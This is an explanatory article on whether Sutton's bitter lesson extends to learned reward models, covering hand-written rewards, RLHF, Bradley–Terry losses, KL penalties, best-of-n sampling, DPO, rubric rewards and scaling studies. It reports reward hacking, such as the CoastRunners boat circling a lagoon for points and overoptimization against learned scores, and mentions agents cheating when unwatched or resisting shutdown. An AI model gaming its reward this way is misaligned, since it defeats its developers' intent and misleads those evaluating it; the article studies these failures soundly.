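# Learned reward models and preference data: does the bitter lesson extend to specifying values?

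## What is the bitter lesson, and how could it apply to values?

The bitter lesson is computer scientist Rich Sutton's conclusion, drawn from seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research, that general methods which use growing computation beat methods based on researchers' knowledge of the task by a large margin (Sutton, 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*). Some researchers now apply the same reasoning to a problem the essay doesn't address, which is how to give an AI system a goal that matches what people want. Because such a goal has proved hard to write down, they try to learn it instead. They collect judgements of what the system does, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the goal. They count on more data and larger models to make the predictions better.

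### Chess, speech and Sutton's two claims

Sutton's first example is computer chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply through possible continuations of the game. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued programs that used human understanding of chess, and according to Sutton, they took the result badly. They said that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy, and it was not how people played chess.

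Chess supports the bitter lesson less cleanly than Sutton's essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, an outsider to the field, points out that Deep Blue evaluated up to roughly 200 million positions a second, but also judged them by about 8,000 features, many drawn from deep knowledge of chess. One feature concerned a rook with a pawn in its way. If the pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue credited the rook with about half the value of an open file, and this detail was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid and guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a purely general learner would have lost to it in 1997. Two decades later AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules, played against itself and became better than any human. Chess therefore supports Sutton's claim that general methods win in the long run,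 but it gives little guidance on how long that takes.

The shift came earlier in speech recognition. In the 1970s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a hidden sequence of states and estimate the probabilities from data. These models needed much more computation, but they won, and over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate natural language processing. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) repeats a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of the statistical approach: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." Deep learning has since taken the move toward statistical methods further.

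Sutton draws two conclusions from this history that are easy to confuse. The first is about computation, whose price has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers nevertheless tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Building in that knowledge does help at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and a method that can use more of it overtakes the system built on human knowledge. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation: search, which tries out possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system to data or experience.

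His other conclusion is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents inside a machine. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that let the machine find and capture such complexity itself. Someone could accept the conclusion about computation and reject this one. Deep Blue, for example, won by computation but also used thousands of hand-made features.

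The conclusion about minds matters more for values, since values are part of what minds contain. Nielsen reports that Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind, thinks the bitter lesson applies more in domains where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Physicists can write down the symmetries of a particle theory and gain a great deal by building them into a network, but nobody has comparable equations for kindness or good advice.

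How much support the essay offers also depends on how strongly one reads it. Rogers distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading only summarizes the past, so anyone who counts on future data and computation to deliver an adequate account of human values needs something closer to the hard reading. Sutton has since called it an interesting question whether large language models are a case of the lesson at all.

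### Writing a reward by hand

An AI system's objective is whatever its training pushes it to achieve. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, a number that the system, or agent, receives as it acts. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less: the agent maximizes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1. This procedure doesn't specify where the rewards come from. Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that, most often, a person has written a program that computes them.

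For some tasks, a very short program can specify the reward. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, used a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every other step. Its developers still had to adopt a particular set of rules, because the usual ones do not always let a computer determine who has won.

The boat race in the video game CoastRunners looked almost as simple. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people see at once that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

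Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The learning had worked. Training rewarded only points, and the agent had found a better way to collect them than finishing the race. The same score had worked well enough for human players because they already wanted to finish.

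DeepMind (2020) explains the CoastRunners case in terms of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps along the way as well as for the final outcome. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which policy is best. In one known exception, the designer gives every position s on the course a number Φ(s), higher nearer the finish, and rewards the agent with Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′ (ignoring discounting). Over a whole run the terms in the middle cancel, so the bonus depends only on where the boat starts and ends. A boat that returns to its starting point therefore gets no net bonus, whereas in CoastRunners every lap of the lagoon brought more points. Even with this safer kind of shaping, the designer must still specify the outcome itself, which DeepMind notes can also be difficult.

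Designers usually deal with such failures by watching the agent and adding terms to its reward. Mathewson describes how Sony AI's developers, working on the racing game Gran Turismo, first rewarded progress around the track and penalized leaving it or hitting a wall. If an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and gather reward without risking a collision, so the developers added a reward for overtaking. OpenAI's team for the strategy game Dota 2 combined many signals from the game, using weights chosen by experts on the game. When the team tried rewarding only winning and penalizing only losing, training was ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle.

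This is the pattern Sutton described, in which human knowledge gives an early advantage. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) says explicitly that extra reward terms tend to be subject to the bitter lesson, because they include people's ideas of how to do a task when the designer meant only to reward the result. It adds that recent studies have found shortcomings in the reward functions of even experienced practitioners.

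### Powerful search and a simple objective

A designer could prevent the lagoon episode by limiting the agent to manoeuvres that people already know, but that would remove much of the reason for using search. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) say they want machine learning to produce solutions such as AlphaGo's Move 37, a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in the program's favour. They do not want an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator. Both results come from searching for high reward among options people have not considered, so only the objective can distinguish them.

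An alignment scheme (a method for making an AI system do what people intend) must allow powerful search, or more general systems will overtake the ones it governs. Its objective must also be simple enough for people to specify. These demands are compatible in Go but conflict in most of the work that people would like to hand over, such as answering emails or running a business. For such work, Leike and colleagues write, the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. A written reward for running a business would have to reward profit and penalize irreversible side effects, cheating while no supervisor is watching, and resistance to being switched off. Each clause is another piece of human knowledge that somebody has to think of and phrase correctly, and the search can exploit whatever they leave out.

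Ready-made measures help little. Researchers commonly score machine translation with BLEU, which counts overlaps between the machine's wording and a human translation. Leike and colleagues describe BLEU and two popular scores for generated images as poor proxies for actual performance, and say that optimizing them directly yields degenerate solutions.

### The reply and its four premises

According to lecture slides from the PEARLS Lab, measures such as BLEU need many custom-written rules and cannot scale, a point supported there with Jelinek's joke about linguists. The proposed solution is to collect people's preferences between outputs and train a reward model on them as a proxy for human judgement. Mathewson writes, "We must apply the bitter lesson to reward design." He sees hand-written rewards as a kind of "human brake", a phrase Alan Turing used in 1945 when describing how much speed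 computing would gain once the brake was removed.

Laid out as an argument, the reply has four premises:

1. What people value is too complex to write down.
2. A general learning method can capture it from judgements.
3. What the method captures improves with more data and computation.
4. That improvement keeps pace with the optimization applied to it.

The claim that values are too complex to write down is close to Sutton's claim about the contents of minds. In its modest form, it says that people can often easily judge whether a result is good, even where they would struggle to put the standard into a precise formula. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives this as a reason why people developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward learned from people's judgements. Leike and colleagues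 allow for a stronger claim, that some intentions have no simple, crisp formalization at all. Learning would then be the only way to specify them.

Leike and colleagues rest their programme on two assumptions. The first is, in substance, that a learning method can capture values from judgements. They reason that most humans manage to learn what others intend, and that machine learning has already succeeded with fuzzy concepts that nobody can define, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. The second is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, which explains why judgements are the right thing to learn from. For example, a person who could not have found Move 37 can still see who won the game. They admit exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, though they think evaluation is again easier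 if the user also asks for an explanation.

They support the ambition by arguing that if any behaviour avoids the known failures, then some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. The reply requires more than the existence of a suitable function, since it may still be out of reach. Mathewson grants that finding a reward function that represents a given goal may be intractable. The judgements are also only indirect evidence of what they are meant to reveal. Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a newsletter post on how developers train language models, observes that nobody has a good reward function for chatbots. Developers rely on a proxy, and assume that the ratings of paid labelers in a controlled setting reflect what later users of the product want.

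Learning values from judgements would be an application of the bitter lesson only if it kept improving with more data and computation, rather than reaching a limit as another technique might. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to a "widespread expectation" that scaling helps to resolve alignment challenges.

The premise about keeping pace is the easiest to overlook, because it sounds like the one about improvement. Suppose that a learned reward badly overrates one output in 1,000, and that an agent searches 100 outputs for the one with the highest score. About one search in ten will include an overrated output. Now suppose that more data makes the reward ten times more reliable, so that it overrates one output in 10,000, but a stronger agent searches 100,000. Each search will include ten overrated outputs on average, and any of them may get the highest score.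 The result is worse even though the reward has improved. How good a learned reward has to be depends on how hard a system searches against it, and the bitter lesson predicts that this search will get stronger. Leike and colleagues similarly conclude that an alignment method that fails to scale with the agents can only be a stopgap.

Clark and Amodei raised an early form of this worry in 2016. Their suggested remedies for the boat included demonstrations by human players, having the agent learn from many similar games what racing games are usually about, and human feedback. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have kept the agent from going around in circles. But they also warned that a reward extrapolated by a neural network could contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal in the real world, so an agent might exploit a learned reward much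 as the boat exploited its score.

### Who has made the argument, and in what form

Few people have defended all four premises together. Leike and colleagues come closest to a full programme. They separate learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which reinforcement learning does. For tasks too complex for a person to evaluate unaided, they propose repeating the procedure, with agents from one round helping the user judge the agents of the next. They present the premises as research questions, say that success is not guaranteed, and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. Mathewson instead worries that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person has to program a reward for every new task. He would build very large datasets of human preferences and learn rewards from them. He expects the judgements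 to keep coming from humans, who disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves from one day to the next.

Roger Dearnaley (2024), in *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, draws on the same essay by Sutton to propose a scheme with no reward model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at about the human level; ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI far beyond it.) He argues that language models learn to imitate deceit and selfishness from the human-written text they train on. Later training on human feedback makes the bad behaviour less likely but cannot remove the capability, and a suitable prompt can bring it back. He would therefore change the training text. In the simplest version, a model would train only on synthetic text in which every character cares about the well-being of all humanity. Dearnaley rejects this version because the model would have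 seen no examples of realistic humans and might badly misunderstand the people it was supposed to serve.

Dearnaley's actual proposal also includes realistic humans in the synthetic text, alongside the well-behaved AIs, and uses tags to mark where an AI starts and stops speaking. Whenever a human in the text acts badly, an AI narrator comments on it. During use, the software starts the model inside the AI's tags and stops it if its output leaves them, so the model learns about selfish behaviour but produces it only as quotation, with commentary. Dearnaley estimates that a human-level system would need about a quadrillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of this text, roughly the equivalent of ten billion books. Paying human authors $10,000 a book would cost about $100 trillion. A language model could write and check the text for about $40 billion at 2024 prices, compared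 with an estimated $100 billion for the whole training run.

The scheme does not fit the four premises neatly. Dearnaley agrees that human values are complex, but he believes that language models already understand them well and lack only the motivation to act on them. He therefore names the goal in a phrase, the collective well-being of all living humans, and lets the model fill in the detail. No agent is searching for a high score from a learned reward, so the problem of keeping pace is different here. The model has to stay in its AI role however capable it becomes, and the synthetic text has to portray good conduct correctly at enormous length. Dearnaley had not tested any of this. He relied on earlier experiments with labelled training text, which by his own account involved far simpler models and problems.

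Other alignment researchers have taken from Sutton a condition that any safety method should meet, without committing to a particular method. On this view, stated clearly in 2025, a solution to AI safety should scale with compute, so that the more computation developers use, the safer the result. RLHF is one candidate. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a longer argument should give more confidence that the winner is honest. A third is a guardrail that estimates the risk of catastrophe more reliably the longer it computes. A method that improves with computation approaches some limit, so the theory behind it must also show that the limit is safe. For a reward learned from judgements, the limit is a model that perfectly predicts what its raters would say.

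## How is an objective learned from preference data?

Developers collect preference data by asking people or AI models which of two or more outputs is better. They then fit a reward model to these choices and either train a policy to score well on it or generate many outputs and keep the highest-scoring one.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Much of this procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. In one such task, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper had to learn to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour,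 the robot could flip, land upright and start again. It had meanwhile practised for about 70 hours of simulated time (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017), of which the clips can have covered at most one hour.

The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of the robot's backward rotation by 1 + 0.3 × its height, plus two smaller terms for the work of its joints and its backward travel. This reward produced a backflip, but OpenAI called it "a lot less elegant". This is weak evidence because the team was comparing two videos of its own work. The researchers also gave the feedback themselves, although DeepMind (2017) cited the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach.

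The benchmark tasks already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agents improved on most of them and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but in Qbert they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

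In a few cases the learned reward worked better than the true one. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it has little to learn from. Raters favoured any progress toward passing, so the learned reward gave the agent credit for partial progress. Raters' judgements can therefore contain the same kind of knowledge about how to do a task that designers put into hand-shaped rewards.

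The agent practised while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model trained on their comparisons. When the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start, the agent sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally over and over. The early clips covered only part of what the game rewards, so the reward model needed new judgements as the agent's behaviour changed.

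The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

### Separating the goal from the behaviour

Christiano and colleagues describe their approach as separating learning a goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. Leike and colleagues later built their research programme on this separation of "what" from "how", and they list several practical advantages. Raters do not have to comment on everything an agent does, because the reward model gives feedback in their place. They can also judge a result without working out which actions led to it, because reinforcement learning does that. Teaching by demonstration leaves that work to the teacher, who must already know how to do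 the task well, so it typically does not lead to performance far above human level.

The separation also helps developers find faults. If an agent misbehaves, they can ask whether the reward model gives high scores to the wrong behaviour or whether the policy has failed to earn high scores. When reinforcement learning improves, they can also use the reward model they already have to train a more capable agent.

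This last advantage explains much of the method's appeal to people who accept the bitter lesson, since developers can apply as much computation to the "how" as they have. But a stronger agent does not improve the "what", so the premise about keeping pace still needs separate support.

### From robots to language models

After researchers had applied the method to narrower language tasks, such as summarization, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's language models. It started from GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT.

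About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, in which the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote responses and the reward model scored them.

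Each ranking covered between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, but pairs from the same ranking have a lot in common. When the team mixed them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model was a language model modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next word. It had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy it scored had 175 billion, because a smaller model needed less computation and a larger one could be unstable to train.

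Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. When both models had 175 billion, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. In these raters' judgement, a better objective improved the outputs more than a hundredfold increase in size. But the test relied on the same kind of judgement that InstructGPT was trained to satisfy. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely adapted to the tastes of particular individuals. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" more broadly.

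The contractors who supplied training data agreed with each other only 72.6 percent of the time. In a separate test, reward models were 69.6 percent accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on.

### Turning choices into scores

Because raters disagree, a reward model has to predict how likely a choice is. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, gives

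P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving each player's chance of winning.

Suppose that a reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A 73 percent of the time. Training compares this prediction with an actual choice through the loss

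loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where log is the natural logarithm. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. For this pair, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss if raters really do choose A 73 percent of the time. If they chose it 95 percent of the time, the best gap would be about 2.9.

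The gap therefore measures how reliably raters choose A, which can differ from how much better A is. If two answers differ only in layout, almost everyone may choose the slightly neater one, and the gap will be large. If one answer contains a dangerous error that most raters miss, the gap will be small. Some developers have also tried to record how strong each preference is. For Llama 2, Meta changed the loss to require a wider gap when raters strongly preferred one answer. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the change for Llama 3 after finding that the benefit shrank with scale, which is a small example of the bitter lesson within reward modelling.

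Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If the reward model gave A a score of 101.2 and B a score of 100.2, its prediction and loss would be the same as for any other scores that put A one point above B. And since raters compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change how well the model fits the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this ambiguity is harmless in the usual kind of training, because such a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

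A reward model trained on comparisons scores a response only relative to other responses to the same prompt. If a medical answer scores 1.2 and a poem scores 0.2, the medical answer isn't necessarily better. No score marks the border between acceptable and unacceptable either, because both responses to a prompt might be harmful, and the rater's choice shows only which one they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

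The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all responses to a prompt lie on a single scale. If raters choose A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C equally often, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88 percent of the time. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The basic formula also doesn't allow for careless mistakes, which people make even when one option is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, which keeps any predicted probability below 95 percent.

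### Limiting how far the policy moves

A policy that pursues the score without restraint can end up producing outputs unlike any that the raters compared, for which the scores may mean little. Developers therefore penalize it for moving away from its starting policy, which is usually the model after it has learned to imitate demonstrations. They measure the movement by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

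KL = the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over outputs y drawn from π.

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy gives output y in response to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the starting policy gives either of two answers with equal probability, and training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. It would be 0.69 nats if the trained policy always gave the same one of those answers, and 13.8 nats if it always gave an answer with a starting probability of one in a million.

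Training then aims to maximize

average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the price of movement. At β = 0.1, an extra nat is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.1 to the average reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among outputs that the reward model can score accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Mathematicians can write down the policy that solves this problem exactly:

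π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If A and B, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, then at β = 1 the best policy gives A 73 percent of the time, just as often as raters would choose it. At β = 0.1, A becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as B. A low price on movement thus turns a divided vote into near-certainty.

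Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible output, so developers usually approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and subtracted the penalty at each token. This training made the model worse at some standard language tasks, but they recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text.

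### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can also improve outputs without any further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n outputs from the starting policy, score them all and keep the best. The outputs that survive follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, so the procedure amounts to a new policy with its own KL divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0 for n = 1, 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

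The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by score and giving each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). An ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of n has probability density n × u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) × log u, over best-of-n outputs. For these outputs log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses the same density to show that the best of n beats a single ordinary output with probability n/(n + 1), or 94 percent for n = 16, as judged by the reward model's scores.

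Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for the divergence, which researchers had often quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. Drawing more samples can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps rising with n. The discrepancy arises when the same output appears more than once in the sample. Any particular long response from a language model is so improbable that repeats are rare, so the formula is close to the true value for long responses.

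With this formula, researchers can compare how much reward best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning each obtain for a given amount of movement. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n sampling matched or outperformed reinforcement learning, but it requires generating n outputs for every answer. Meta trained Llama 2 on the winning outputs, which avoided this repeated sampling when the model was in use. The same measure of movement is also useful for studying overoptimization, the stage at which the learned score still rises while real quality falls.

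### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The exact solution above gives the best policy for any reward. Solved for the reward instead, it reads

r(x,y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β × log Z(x).

On this reading, every trained policy contains an implicit reward, which is high for outputs that training has made more likely and low for outputs that it has made less likely. The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, where only differences count. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

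loss = −log sigmoid(β × log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β × log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

Developers can minimize this loss on stored comparisons much as they would train a classifier, without generating new outputs. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. At β = 0.1, the policy predicts a 73 percent chance that the chosen response is preferred once it has raised the odds of that response over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. If both responses are 100 tokens long, this requires an average advantage of about 10 percent per token.

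In tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO performed as well as PPO or better. However, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when implicit rewards like DPO's are used to judge other outputs, they generally predict preferences less well than explicit reward models do. DPO also gives up some of the advantages of separating "what" from "how", because a single network holds both the goal and the behaviour. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, the same arrangement that led to the endless rallies in Pong.

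### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

*CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating evaluation criteria automatically, sorts current reward models into scalar, generative and rubric-based models. A scalar reward model, the kind InstructGPT used, is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number without giving reasons for it. Developers train it directly on comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss.

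A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, and a program extracts the score. The model usually discusses the response first, then ends with a score such as 3 out of 5 or a statement that one response is better, as *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) illustrates. Developers can create such a judge just by instructing an existing language model. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions that tells the judge to explain its comparison before giving a verdict and to ignore the order and length of the responses.

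Developers can also train a judge for the purpose. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) describes one trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to reason from written criteria to a score. In the second, it reviews its reasoning and scores the text again, receiving the highest reward for correcting a mistake and a harsh penalty for changing a correct score.

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often written for one prompt, with a weight for each criterion. A judge, usually a language model, scores the response on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes this as r(x,y) = Σ wₖ × s(cₖ,x,y), where wₖ is the weight of criterion cₖ and s is the score on it. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for urging emergency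 care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for plain language. A response that urges emergency care in plain language but asks nothing gets 6 points out of 8.

People can write the criteria, as in *Autorubric* (2026), where experts curated an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts. A language model can also write them. In Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method that *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) summarizes, the model works from the question and a reference answer. Another method, OpenRubrics, extracts criteria from preference data by contrasting chosen and rejected responses. *Rubricon* (October 2026) reports using automatically generated and refined rubrics to train a 9-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, a set of health-related prompts.

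The three forms overlap in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generative reward model that learns to score responses on each criterion in a rubric. The training target for each criterion is the median of the scores that several stronger models gave the response.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that scalar rewards are structurally inadequate because they combine several qualities into one number, whereas a rubric keeps them separate. This makes it easier to see why a response scored badly, but when the rubric scores are combined in a weighted sum, the policy still learns from a single number. The survey also cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria will completely miss some possible true reward. As stated, that result counts against a fixed rubric at least as much as against a scalar model. Learned rewards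 were also supposed to make it unnecessary to write criteria down, and rubrics bring back some of that work, although a language model now does much of it.

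## Do reward models get better with more data and compute?

Reward models predict raters' choices better as developers give them more comparisons and more parameters. The improvement is clearest when one response contains a definite mistake and weakest when raters choose by taste.

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Random guessing gets 50 percent. Accuracy measures only how well the model predicts raters' choices, before anyone has trained a policy on its scores.

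### The first scaling curves

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI's language models to summarize Reddit posts. They compared seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percent, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 percent. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single human.

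At this rate, each further gain of the same size takes twice as many new comparisons as the last. If the figures are percentage points, another 5.5 points from data alone would take five doublings, or about two million comparisons. Labelers had already spent thousands of hours on the original set. Cheaper computation lowers the cost of training larger reward models, but not the cost of collecting human judgements.

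The larger model was also better at detecting when the researchers had swapped the roles of the people in a summary. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the correct version higher 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, even the larger model was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time.

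*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a language model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two responses or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Accuracy again rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of data or model size, although the pattern was more complicated on some datasets, including the summarization comparisons.

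Scale also helped reward models learn conflicting aims. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. When Bai and colleagues trained on both kinds of comparison, larger models did better on both, and their accuracy depended less on the exact mix of the two. This supports the hope that a large enough model can learn several values together without anyone writing down how to balance them.

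The team also tested its models on comparisons that researchers had prepared to represent helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The reward model scored 86 percent, above a reported human average of 75 percent. But in all three of its confident mistakes, it rated a polished, misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the higher-rated answer explained US presidential elections and got the number of electors wrong. Bai and colleagues suggest the model may have failed because people had written these answers, whereas all its training examples came from language models.

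### Fifteen million votes

Public forums can supply preference data without paid labelers, because their users have already voted on each other's answers. In *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the roughly 15 million pairs this produced. They then measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources, which they sorted into three classes.

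Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that is well written but contains a factual error, misses the point or leaves something out. On these tests, loss fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same proportion. Wang and colleagues infer that the weaknesses that policies exploit in reward models may come from too little training data.

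The six objective tests have checkable answers in areas such as programming, mathematics and science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Someone who tried only the smallest model would have concluded that training on forum votes does not help a reward model judge correctness.

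Subjective tests record which response a judge preferred. Wang and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, ratings by trained annotators, and judgements by GPT-4. On these tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose with more training, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

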